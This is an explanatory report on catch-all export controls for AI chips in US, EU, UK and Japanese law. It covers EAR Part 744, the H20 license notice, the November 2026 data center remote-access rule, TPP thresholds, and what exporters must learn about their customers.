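# Auditing catch-all export controls on AI chips through company inspections and end-user checks

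## What is a catch-all export control, and how does it differ from a control list?

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Most cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, chemicals, sensors and computer chips. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the main rules for these items, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022, BIS has used the EAR to limit Chinese companies' access to AI chips, the processors that developers use to train and run large AI models.

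A government can require export licenses through a control list or a catch-all control. A control list describes items by their technical properties and specifies which countries they need a license to be exported to. A catch-all control requires a license because of who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with the item, even if the list doesn't require one. Officials check compliance with both by inspecting exporters' records and stock and by visiting buyers abroad. How much these checks can prove depends heavily on which kind of control they are checking.

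### Exports, re-exports, transfers and licenses

The simplest kind of export is a shipment out of the country. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), the EU's law on dual-use trade, also counts emailing a controlled file, making one accessible to someone outside the Union, and describing controlled technology over the telephone.

American export rules also apply to items that have already left the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reexport*, the section of the EAR that defines the term, any shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another is a re-export. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within a single foreign country. If a US manufacturer sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, American rules still apply when the distributor ships it to Jakarta (a re-export) or sells it to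 another firm in Singapore (a transfer). Items made abroad can also be covered. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's direct-product rules, a chip from a foundry in Asia can be subject to the EAR because the foundry relied on American technology or software. The EU regulation uses "re-export" more narrowly, roughly for foreign goods that leave the Union again.

A license is permission to export, which EU texts call an authorisation. An individual EU authorisation covers one exporter and one end user or consignee, and normally lasts up to two years. The application must state the end user, the destination country and the end use. General authorisations are open to every exporter who meets their conditions, and American license exceptions serve a similar purpose.

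A license requirement lets officials review a deal before the goods leave and then approve or refuse it, so it is not a ban. The rules on who must apply are separate from the policy for judging applications. For instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau, but exporters still had to apply.

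### How a control list works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's duties under American law: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. Applying the control list requires only the first two.

The exporter first classifies the item by finding its entry on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number, and most describe the item by technical parameters. For AI chips, the main entry is 3A090 and the main parameter is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. A related entry, 4A090, covers computers that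 contain such chips.

The entry also gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter looks these up in the Country Chart, a grid with countries down the side and reasons for control along the top. An X in the relevant cell means the item needs a license for that country, unless an exception applies. If the cell is blank, the list does not require a license. An item that fits no entry is labeled EAR99, a residual category, and the exporter can skip the chart.

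Companies do most of this classification themselves. They can ask BIS for a ruling, but a wrong classification does not excuse a missing license. Companies sometimes misclassify items, either by accident or deliberately. Still, whether a license is required depends on the item and its destination, and a second engineer with the same data sheet should reach the same result.

### How a catch-all works

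The catch-all side of the EAR covers the remaining facts (who receives the item, what they do with it, and what else they do). *Steps for Using the EAR* divides ten "general prohibitions" into two groups. The first three are product controls, which the list and the Country Chart define. The other seven concern activities and apply to all items subject to the EAR, whether or not they are on the list, unless the rules provide otherwise. The fifth, on end uses and end users, is the catch-all control itself, and license exceptions generally do not apply to it.

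The Bureau of Industry and Security's overview of this part of the regulations begins with nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. Exporters need a license to send any item subject to the EAR, even a pump or a desktop computer, to a defined weapons activity. They have to form a view about the buyer instead of looking up the answer in a grid, and the buyer may have good reason to mislead them.

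Governments make the task easier by publishing lists of names. The American Entity List identifies foreign parties to whom exports need a license, and a Japanese list flags foreign organizations of concern. Checking a name against a list is almost as mechanical as using the Country Chart, but it catches only parties that trade under names officials already know, so it will miss a company registered last month.

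The United States adopted catch-all controls in the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which President George H. W. Bush announced in December 1990, after Western firms had helped to equip Iraq's weapons programs. The initiative required a license for otherwise uncontrolled goods when the exporter knew, or had been told by the government, that they would be used in missile, chemical or biological weapons projects. The EU included a catch-all in its first common dual-use regulation in 1994. The export-control regimes, informal groups of supplier states that agree on common lists, also adopted the approach. In 2003 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods, issued a statement of understanding on non-listed items. It commits them to require a license for such items once the authorities have informed the exporter of a military end use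 in an embargoed country.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 28 April 2004 then obliged all states to establish domestic controls against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including controls over related materials, equipment and technology. The resolution calls for end-user controls, but it defines related materials by reference to treaties and national lists and does not spell out a catch-all, so each government wrote its own.

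### Three triggers, four legal texts

A catch-all control needs a rule for when the exporter's duty begins. That duty commonly begins when the exporter knows of a forbidden use, has grounds to suspect one, or has been informed of one by the government.

| | Exporter knows | Exporter suspects | Government informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | License required | No separate trigger; "knowledge" includes "reason to know" | License required |
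| EU, Article 4 | Exporter must notify the authority, which decides | License required only where national law provides for it | License required |
| United Kingdom | Exporter must notify the authority, which decides | No export for weapons of mass destruction purposes unless inquiries settle the doubt | License required |
| Japan | Exporter assesses the risk and applies for a license | Part of the same assessment | License required |

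The American and European rules differ on what an exporter must do when it knows how an item will be used. The Bureau of Industry and Security's weapons-related sections forbid export without a license if, at the time of export, "you know" that the item is for the use in question, and they add that the term includes more than positive knowledge. This duty applies without any action by an official. Under Article 4(2) of the EU regulation, an exporter who "is aware" of a listed use must notify the national authority, which then decides whether to require a license. A European inspector can therefore look for the notification, while an American inspector has to ask whether the company should have applied for a license.

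Article 4 sets a lower threshold for the authority than for the exporter. The authority may inform an exporter that items "are or may be intended" for a weapons use. Under Article 4(2), the exporter must notify the authority only if it is aware that the items "are intended" for such a use, not if it merely thinks this possible.

Article 4(3) lets member states close that gap with a "grounds for suspecting" test. According to a May 2026 table in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), Ireland, Italy, Austria, Finland, Sweden and the Flemish and Walloon Regions of Belgium have adopted such a test, but Germany, France, the Netherlands and Poland have not. A Finnish company with a well-founded suspicion about a buyer therefore needs a license, while a German company with the same suspicion about the same buyer might not need one.

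Europe's catch-all control also covers fewer uses than readers of American chip rules might expect. Article 4 covers weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, military end use in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for unlawfully exported military goods. "Military end-use" means incorporation into listed military items, or the use of equipment or unfinished products to make them. A server used to help design a missile probably falls under Article 4, but one that a Chinese internet company uses to train a chatbot does not.

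Articles 9 and 10 work differently, though they are often called catch-all controls. Article 9 allows a member state to restrict items outside the EU list for reasons of public security or human rights, including by drawing up a national list. Under Article 10, an exporter in another member state needs a license for an item on that list if the exporter's own authority has informed it of a use of concern. Bird & Bird's *New EU export controls* points out that this provision puts no due diligence duty on the exporter, who can wait to hear from officials. The Commission gathers the national lists in one publication, most recently in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

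British law derives from the EU's and adds a stricter suspicion test for weapons of mass destruction. Under *The Export Control Order 2008*, a person with grounds for suspecting that an unlisted item will be used for such weapons may not export it unless, after "all reasonable enquiries", that person is satisfied that it will not be. This is the only one of the four texts that makes the inquiry part of the trigger. The British threshold is higher for conventional military uses. According to the government's guidance, *Military end-use controls*, the control applies when the exporter is aware of the use or officials have informed the exporter in writing, and only for embargoed destinations. Northern Ireland is an exception because Regulation 2021/821 applies there directly, according to the official notice *NTE 2021/12* (2021).

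Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI, 2025) describes a catch-all control as a system that requires exporters to apply for a license for goods that may be used to develop weapons. Japan revised its rules in 2025, with effect from 9 October. The revision divides the goods into two categories, one of which is for items with a high risk of dual use, including certain semiconductors (Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 2025). The larger change concerns conventional weapons. According to Baker McKenzie's *Updates regarding export controls and sanctions against the Russian Federation, etc*, exporters of machine tools, integrated circuits or drone parts must now judge for themselves whether there is a significant risk that their goods will be used for conventional weapons. METI also expanded its End User List to include foreign organizations that need to be checked for possible links to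 conventional weapons.

The government notice leaves the least to judgment of the three triggers, and in the United States it also has the broadest scope. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) amended the EAR so that a notice can stop shipments already in transit, including items that are not on any control list. The exporter may not complete the shipment until it has a license, regardless of what it knew when the goods left the warehouse.

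### The strict sense and the broad sense

People use "catch-all" in two senses, and may switch between them without saying so when discussing AI chips. In the strict sense, a catch-all covers only items that are not on the control list. For example, Article 4 of the EU regulation applies only to items "not listed in Annex I", the EU's control list. In the broad sense, a catch-all also covers listed items going to a country for which the list alone requires no license.

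The American controls on AI chips that depend on who the user is are mostly catch-alls in the broad sense. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* describes the central one. Wherever the buyer is located, listed AI chips need a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's group of countries under US arms embargo, which includes China. This rule is not a catch-all in the strict sense, because the chips it covers are already on the control list.

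The broad sense matters more in America than in Europe because the two lists work differently. The EU requires a license to export Annex I items anywhere outside its customs territory. General authorisations ease trade with friendly countries, but the items stay within the licensing system. Article 12 withdraws national general authorisations from an exporter who knows of a weapons use or has been told of one by the authority. The American Country Chart has blank cells, which allow a listed chip to be exported without any license unless a control on the user or the use applies.

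### One server under both kinds of control

Suppose a company in California wants to sell a server with eight AI chips. Each chip has a TPP of 16,000, so the server's total TPP is 128,000.

If the buyer is in Shanghai, the company needs a license under the list because the chips exceed the threshold and China is in Group D:5. It needs one even if the buyer will use the server only to forecast the weather.

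Until November 2026, the control list alone did not require a license for AI chips sold to Malaysia. Whether a sale needed one depended on who owned the buyer and what the buyer planned to do with the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, added a license requirement for AI chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS judged the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Diversion is the movement of an item to a user, place or use that the rules forbid. Exporters to these countries can now usually look up whether they need a license instead of having to judge it themselves. They still need to know who owns the buyer, however, because sales to companies with US headquarters or a US parent remain exempt if the exporter reports them.

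If the buyer is in Osaka, the list doesn't require a license, but the catch-all still applies. The exporter has to ask whether the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese and who the buyer's customers are, because the November 2026 rule covers data centers that rent out computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a license is necessary when the exporter has "knowledge" that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Group D:5 or Macau. At 128,000 TPP per server, it takes 94 of these servers to exceed that figure. If the Osaka firm signs its first Chinese customer a year after delivery, the data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, would have to obtain the license, and the seller in California might never hear of it.

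A server with much slower chips might fit no entry on the list. It would then be classified as EAR99, and the company could sell it in Osaka or Kuala Lumpur with almost no paperwork. But the company would still need a license if it knew that the buyer would use the server to develop missiles for a weapons program. This requirement is a catch-all control in the strict sense, and it applies regardless of the server's technical specifications.

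### What an auditor can count

An auditor testing compliance with a control list can first identify every shipment of 3A090 and 4A090 items to the countries in question, then match each one to a license or an exception. Any unmatched shipment is a violation or an error. An exporter can defeat this test with a false classification or a false address, but the auditor can check these by opening the crate, reading the data sheet or visiting the address.

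No such population exists for the Osaka sales. To count the shipments that needed a license, the auditor would have to know who really owned each buyer, who rented its machines, and what the exporter knew on the day of shipment. Some of these facts will be in the exporter's files, but others will be in a contract between two foreign companies or not recorded at all. A careful exporter with an honest customer would have a file with no license and no warning signs, and so would an exporter that deliberately avoided asking questions. Government notices are the exception, because each has a date and an addressee, so an auditor can check what the company shipped afterwards.

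Even the rule that defines the population can be disputed. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS said in the introduction to its November 2026 rule that the older control on Chinese-owned buyers had always covered sales to other companies' data centers if a Chinese company was the main remote user. BIS advised companies that had read the control more narrowly to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about such past deployments contestable. Two auditors with the same shipping records would count different numbers of missing licenses if one followed BIS's reading and the other followed the narrower one.

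## Which catch-all duties apply to AI chips under United States rules?

The American catch-all duties are in Part 744 of the EAR. *EAR Part 744*, a set of training slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues at BIS, presents its provisions as catch-all controls. The older sections deal with weapons and military users and apply to almost any product. Since October 2022 BIS has added others that concern only advanced computing. An exporter of AI chips has to consider all of them, because a sale that needs no license under one section can still need one under another.

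| Section | Items covered | Use or user that triggers the duty | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744.2 to 744.4 | Any item subject to the EAR | Nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons | Most of the world, with variations by weapon |
| 744.6 | Activities of US persons, even with no American item | Support for those weapons or for military intelligence | Wherever the US person is |
| 744.22 | Any item subject to the EAR | Military-intelligence uses and users | A short list of countries, including China, Russia and Iran |
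| 744.23(a)(1) | Chips and computers, including ordinary ones | Supercomputers | Group D:5 and Macau |
| 744.23(a)(2) | Any item subject to the EAR | Factories that make advanced chips | Group D:5 and Macau |
| 744.23(a)(3) | Listed AI chips, and computers containing them | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Group D:5 or Macau | Worldwide |
| 744.24 | Listed AI chips, computers containing them, related software and technology | Data centers that give such companies more than 12 million TPP | Worldwide, outside the United States |

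The duty in every row depends on the exporter's knowledge, which in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. The rows differ in what the exporter has to know. The sections that cover every product forbid only a narrow use, one that most honest customers have nothing to do with. The two sections at the bottom of the table cover nearly any use, but only for a few product lines.

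These duties also matter for sales to China, where the control list already requires a license for AI chips. Since January 2026, BIS has considered case by case whether to license sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires that no end-use or end-user control prohibits the deal, and that the buyer screens its customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. An exporter applying for a license must therefore still make the catch-all inquiry.

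### Weapons and military intelligence

The weapons sections predate AI chips by decades. BIS's *Control Policy* (2024), the text of Part 744 as of March 2024, extends the same approach to military intelligence in Section 744.22. That section requires a license for any item subject to the EAR that the exporter knows is meant, even in part, for a military-intelligence use or user in one of the countries concerned. Military-intelligence users are the intelligence and reconnaissance organizations of a country's armed forces. Section 744.21 covers military users more generally, but for China it applies only to the items in a supplement to Part 744.

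Section 744.6 regulates the activities of "U.S. persons," who are American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law, and anyone in the United States. They need a license to support a weapons program or a military-intelligence user. Support can mean shipping foreign goods that the EAR does not otherwise cover, or doing any work that the person knows may assist such a program or user. An American engineer in Dubai who tuned a cluster for a Chinese military-intelligence unit would need a license even if the cluster contained no American technology. An inspector who checked only shipping records would miss this work, because the engineer shipped nothing.

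The Entity List, in section 744.11, applies to the parties it names. Its entries usually cover everything subject to the EAR, so a listed company cannot buy even a slow processor without a license, whether or not chip controls otherwise apply to its country.

### The 2025 policy statement on training AI models

On May 13, 2025, BIS (2025) issued a policy statement on how the weapons and military-intelligence sections apply to AI. It describes three activities that may need a license:

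- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train AI models for parties with headquarters in Group D:5 or Macau;
- transferring chips that a provider already has to that use;
- any support or work by a US person that may assist such training.

The condition at the head of the list limits all three activities to cases where the party knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or by military intelligence. The statement was therefore not a general ban on training models for Chinese customers abroad. A data center in Johor that trained a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer would not have met the condition. The statement also covered only training, which BIS defines as feeding a model large quantities of data and using optimization algorithms to improve it, so it did not apply to customers who only wanted to run a finished model.

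Exporters seem unlikely to have the required knowledge often, because the chips ship before training begins, when nobody may have decided what the model is for. Even after training, the same model can answer customers' questions and sort satellite images. However, BIS warned that, even without proof of a violation, it may add foreign parties to the Entity List for training models that could support such uses.

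Neither the statement nor earlier official advice restricted ordinary commercial renting. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's older position that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. Under that position, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent one abroad.

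### Supercomputers and chip factories

In October 2022 BIS added section 744.23, which covers computing projects whose individual parts may be ordinary. Clause (a)(1) requires a license for chips and computers that the exporter knows will go into a supercomputer in a Group D:5 country or Macau, or into components for one. The EAR defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at their highest 64-bit rate, would reach the 64-bit threshold.

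AI chips bound for China already need a license under the list, so the clause mainly affects other parts. When BIS introduced it, the clause covered chips and computers under several list entries, including ordinary processors that a Chinese company could otherwise buy freely. Whether the sale of a thousand server processors needs a license therefore depends on what other equipment will be in the same room.

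Clause (a)(2) covers any item subject to the EAR, even a pump or a bottle of solvent, if the exporter knows that it will be used to develop or produce chips at a facility that makes advanced chips in Macau or a Group D:5 country. For logic chips, which include AI processors, "advanced" means roughly the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or newer.

This clause also requires a license for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the control list if the exporter knows that the item will go to a chip factory in one of these countries but does *not* know whether the factory makes advanced chips. This trigger is unusual because elsewhere in Part 744 an exporter that has learned nothing may have no duty. An auditor can test for this lack of knowledge fairly easily by checking whether the exporter's file shows what the factory makes.

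### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added clause (a)(3) to stop Chinese companies from using foreign subsidiaries to buy chips they could not import. Under this clause, a buyer's ownership can trigger a license requirement even in countries where the list does not, so a server for the Frankfurt office of a Hangzhou company needs a license.

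The requirement took effect on November 17, 2023, but BIS published guidance on it as late as May 31, 2026. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026) describes the guidance as clarifying an existing duty. Critics charged that it revealed an enforcement gap, and that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms had been able to obtain chips without the licenses they should have needed. BIS replied that the rule dated from 2023.

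BIS's reply is correct about the law but doesn't answer the charge. If the rule dates from 2023, an unlicensed sale to a Chinese subsidiary in 2024 was a violation, and the question is whether anyone was checking for such sales. The guidance alone doesn't show whether they were, since agencies also clarify rules because companies ask about them. Some confusion was understandable. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for the same chips, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS then had to clarify that certain older chip controls remained in effect, according to a National Law Review (2026) article on the November 2026 rule.

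The clause covers chips "for an entity" of the restricted kind. BIS claims, based on the word "for", that the clause has always covered sales to other companies' data centers, but this is disputed. Under BIS's reading, such a sale is covered if the Chinese-owned company buys the chips, directly or through others, or is their exclusive or primary remote user. Holland & Knight quote BIS as defining such a user by a share of more than 50 percent of total compute.

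National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is sardonic about a prohibition that companies discovered three years after it supposedly began. It reports that the 2023 text did not expressly mention computing sold as a service, and that companies built data centers in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers in apparent compliance with the law. BIS's earlier advice on cloud services supports the companies' reading of the rule, though the phrase "for an entity" is loose enough to support BIS's reading too.

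It is also unclear what the 50 percent is a percentage of. In the passage Holland & Knight quote, BIS refers to the data center's computing capacity. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) describes the test as depending on who mainly uses the item, and raises doubts about renting "bare-metal" servers, which are whole machines reserved for one customer. A Chinese company that rents 80 such servers in a data center of 10,000 would use all of the computing power of those 80 but less than 1 percent of the data center's.

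The November rule also added a provision to clause (a)(3) for foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs. A foundry now needs a license to send an advanced AI chip anywhere if the chip's designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized" by BIS. The provision is meant for Chinese designers that have their chips made abroad, but it also affects others. Holland & Knight note that Israeli design companies cannot qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

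### Notices to individual companies: the H20

An is-informed notice from BIS creates a license requirement regardless of what the exporter knew. BIS can issue one to a single company or publish one for everybody by amending the EAR. Under the standard clause, an official may give notice by telephone but must follow up in writing within two working days. A company that has received no notice must still apply the knowledge test itself. Section 744.1 lists nine is-informed clauses, including those for weapons, US persons and military intelligence.

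The best-known example is the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rules. The list sets its thresholds by TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. The H20's TPP of 2,368 was just below one threshold of 2,400. Another threshold covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, but the H20's density was about 2.9. Nvidia could therefore sell it to Chinese customers without a license.

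On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export its H20 chip, according to a company filing the following week. The requirement covered exports to China and the rest of Group D:5, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. It also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or the two combined. These measure how fast data moves between the processor and its memory or to other chips, and total processing performance (TPP) includes neither. The government said it was acting on the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, which is the use covered by clause (a)(1).

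The notice imposed a license requirement even if Nvidia knew of no such supercomputer and the government had not shown that a particular customer was building one. Five days later, the government told Nvidia that the requirement would remain in effect indefinitely, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July 2025, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licenses would be granted, so officials could relax the requirement without rewriting a rule.

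The H20 notice was in effect a small control list for one company, and an auditor who has the letter can check compliance with it as easily as with an ordinary control list. But such letters bind only the companies that receive them, and the public often learns of them only when the recipient has to inform its shareholders. An outside auditor without the letter would find that the H20 falls below every published threshold and pass the shipment.

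### The data center control

Section 744.24, which BIS published on November 19, 2026, is the first American control to base a license requirement on how much computing power a data center rents out. Exporters need a license for listed AI chips if they know that the chips are destined for a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for the companies that clause (a)(3) restricts. The requirement also covers related software, related technology, and servers that contain the chips. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, which has its own paragraph in the AI chip entry.

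The data center can be in any foreign country, including one to which companies can otherwise ship chips freely. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that the rule's text does not cover facilities in the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. A Shenzhen company's contract with a data center in Malaysia can therefore trigger a license requirement that the same contract with a data center in Virginia would not.

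**The threshold in chips.** Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group, and the threshold is 12,000,000. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It therefore takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, or 95 servers of eight chips each. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and has a TPP of 36,000, so 334 chips are enough, or 42 servers. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* estimates 223 chips for the B300, a later Blackwell model.

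The threshold is fixed, so it will take fewer machines to reach it with each new generation of chips unless BIS raises it. It is already low compared with the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which allowed each customer 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license. The two are not quite comparable, because the older allowance counted chips shipped to a customer, while the new threshold counts computing power that a data center makes available to certain customers, whoever owns the chips.

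TPP is also a rate, so the threshold doesn't account for how long a customer has access. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend has access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, and so does one with a five-year lease. The test appears to count both equally, although the second company could do several hundred times as much computing. The law firms' summaries also leave it unclear whether BIS counts each customer separately. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold in terms of access for "a" restricted company, while WilmerHale refers to the access that such companies receive. If BIS does count each customer separately, a data center could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms without triggering the section.

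The 50 percent test in section 744.23(a)(3) still applies alongside the new threshold, and the two cover different data centers. The examples below assume that all the chips are H100s and that BIS's reading of the older clause is right.

| Chips in the data center | Chips one Chinese company uses | TPP it can access | Share of the data center | License required under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 6.3 million | 67% | 744.23(a)(3) |
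| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | 10% | 744.24 |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | 67% | Both |
| 10,000 | 500 | 7.9 million | 5% | Neither |

**Linked data centers.** BIS adds together the capacity of sites that work as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer over several buildings. Katten describes such sites as sharing resources, balancing workloads or replicating data. The link can be purely digital. If a Chinese customer uses 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Osaka as one pool, it has 12.7 million TPP and the section applies. If the two sites run separately, each provides 6.3 million and the section doesn't apply. The difference may be in how the network is configured, which a visitor can't determine by counting racks and the operator can change the day after the visit.

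The section also covers indirect access. The words "to or for" extend it beyond the data center's own customers, so access through an intermediary, such as a Singaporean reseller, counts. According to Holland & Knight, BIS goes further in its introduction to the rule and includes customers from unrestricted countries that train advanced models for a Group D:5 company, take part in such training, or provide the company with models. On that reading, a data center could fall within the section because one of its customers, a Korean start-up with no Chinese owners, builds a model under contract for a firm in Shenzhen. The seller of the chips would be two contracts removed from that work. BIS expects the seller to obtain the data center's own customer checks, and if the data center can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew.

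**Later changes of use.** A data center that takes on restricted customers after delivery needs its own license, because BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer. According to WilmerHale, this applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and American-owned data centers abroad are not exempt. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a supplier who ships without a license must tell the recipient about this future duty.

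Re-exporters and transferors who know of the prohibited use cannot avoid the catch-all duties by building the chips into a foreign product. They cannot rely on the *de minimis* rule, which normally places foreign-made items with only a small share of controlled American content outside the EAR.

This is also where the section's legal basis looks weakest. A sale from California to Osaka is plainly an export, but when an Osaka data center signs a Chinese customer, no chip moves and the owner stays the same, so BIS's authority depends on calling the new contract a transfer. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. The firm considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule. A court that rejected BIS's theory might still uphold the license requirement at the time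 of sale, but the duty on operators would be at risk.

An exporter that files a report with BIS does not need a license if the data center provides computing power only for a commercial recommender system. Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, such as the next clip in a video app. It must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose, and it must not generate new content. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), some social media and e-commerce companies are likely to benefit.

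The exemption depends on what software is running, which can change much faster than the hardware. Chips that rank videos during the day could train a language model at night. The filing gives an auditor a list of the data centers that rely on the exemption, but confirming that they qualify would require continuing access to workload records.

Data centers that already provided "significant" computing services to restricted companies have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. BIS does not define "significant", but WilmerHale thinks it probably refers to the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. WilmerHale also notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licenses would lift.

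BIS will judge license applications case by case, and *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* lists which factors it will use as an open question. BIS has threatened future export restrictions on operators that do not obtain a license, but it has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time and is still waiting for an answer when the 90 days end.

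## What must an exporter find out about its customer?

Most catch-all duties on AI chips depend on what the exporter knows. The EAR defines knowledge broadly enough that a company can't protect itself by staying ignorant, but for most sales it prescribes no procedure for investigating the customer. BIS has filled part of that gap with guidance, and in its November 2026 rule it tells companies that supply data centers what information to collect.

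### What counts as knowledge

Under section 772.1 of the EAR, a company knows of a circumstance if it has positive knowledge of it or "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence." "Reason to know" and "reason to believe" are variants of the same term. Officials can infer this awareness from evidence that a company consciously disregarded facts it knew or willfully avoided learning others, which lawyers call willful blindness.

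An exporter may have knowledge in the legal sense if it disregards or avoids facts about where its products will go. For example, a sales manager might ship servers after a distributor emails that some will go on to Shenzhen, or might tell distributors never to mention destinations in writing. A manager who asked sensible questions and received convincing lies probably does not have knowledge, even if the servers end up in Shenzhen.

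The EAR doesn't define "high probability" as a number. If a manufacturer with twenty distributors hears from a reliable source that one of them is smuggling, but not which one, the chance that any given distributor is the smuggler is 5 percent. Few people would call that high, so the report alone probably doesn't give the manufacturer knowledge about a particular sale. But if it kept shipping to all twenty without asking any questions, investigators could treat that as willful avoidance.

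A company can also be responsible for what its employees know. In July 2025 BIS fined the chip design software company Cadence $95 million. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary knowingly transferred American technology to organizations that develop supercomputers.

Investigators work out what a company knew months or years after the sale, when they already know where the goods went. An exporter that asked questions and kept the answers can show what it believed at the time. Without those records, it has little evidence to counter the inference that it didn't want to know. Companies therefore check their customers even where no rule specifies how.

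BIS can also make exporters aware of risks by publishing warnings. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) points out that three documents BIS issued on May 13, 2025 rely on the "high probability" part of the definition. In one, BIS said there was a high probability that the design and production of certain Chinese AI chips had required an American license. A data center operator that uses such chips can no longer easily claim that it was unaware of this risk.

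### The general know-your-customer guidance

Under BIS's standing guidance, in a supplement to Part 732 of the EAR, an exporter has no duty to verify what the customer says if the transaction raises no red flags and no specific rule requires more. This is more lenient than the definition of knowledge might suggest. Once a red flag appears, the exporter must inquire and then reassess everything it has learned. If it can't resolve the concern, it should hold the shipment and either apply for a license or take the matter to BIS.

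The guidance also warns companies against "self-blinding," which means cutting off information that would normally reach them, for example by having sales staff discourage customers from discussing the end use. BIS would usually treat a policy of avoiding bad news as an aggravating factor when setting a penalty.

The general red flags include a buyer that is reluctant to discuss the end use, orders a product that doesn't fit its business, offers cash for expensive equipment, or declines routine installation and maintenance. A freight forwarder named as the final destination is also a red flag. These signs are most useful when the seller knows what a normal customer looks like. They are less helpful for AI servers, because many honest buyers are new companies that exist only to rent out computing power, and almost any order would fit that business.

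### Red flags for AI chips

Another of the May 2025 documents covers the diversion of AI chips. Its red flags include a customer that started buying advanced chips only after the October 2022 controls, and a data center that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the equipment. BIS also advised exporters to find out who owns a new customer and where its ultimate parent is headquartered, and to get written certifications of the end use and end user.

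The site is easier to check than the buyer's history. A building without an adequate power supply can't run a thousand AI chips, and a seller can often confirm the supply with a utility or an engineer. A first purchase of AI chips after October 2022 is a weaker warning sign. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and demand for AI chips then rose around the world, so many honest companies also bought their first ones after October.

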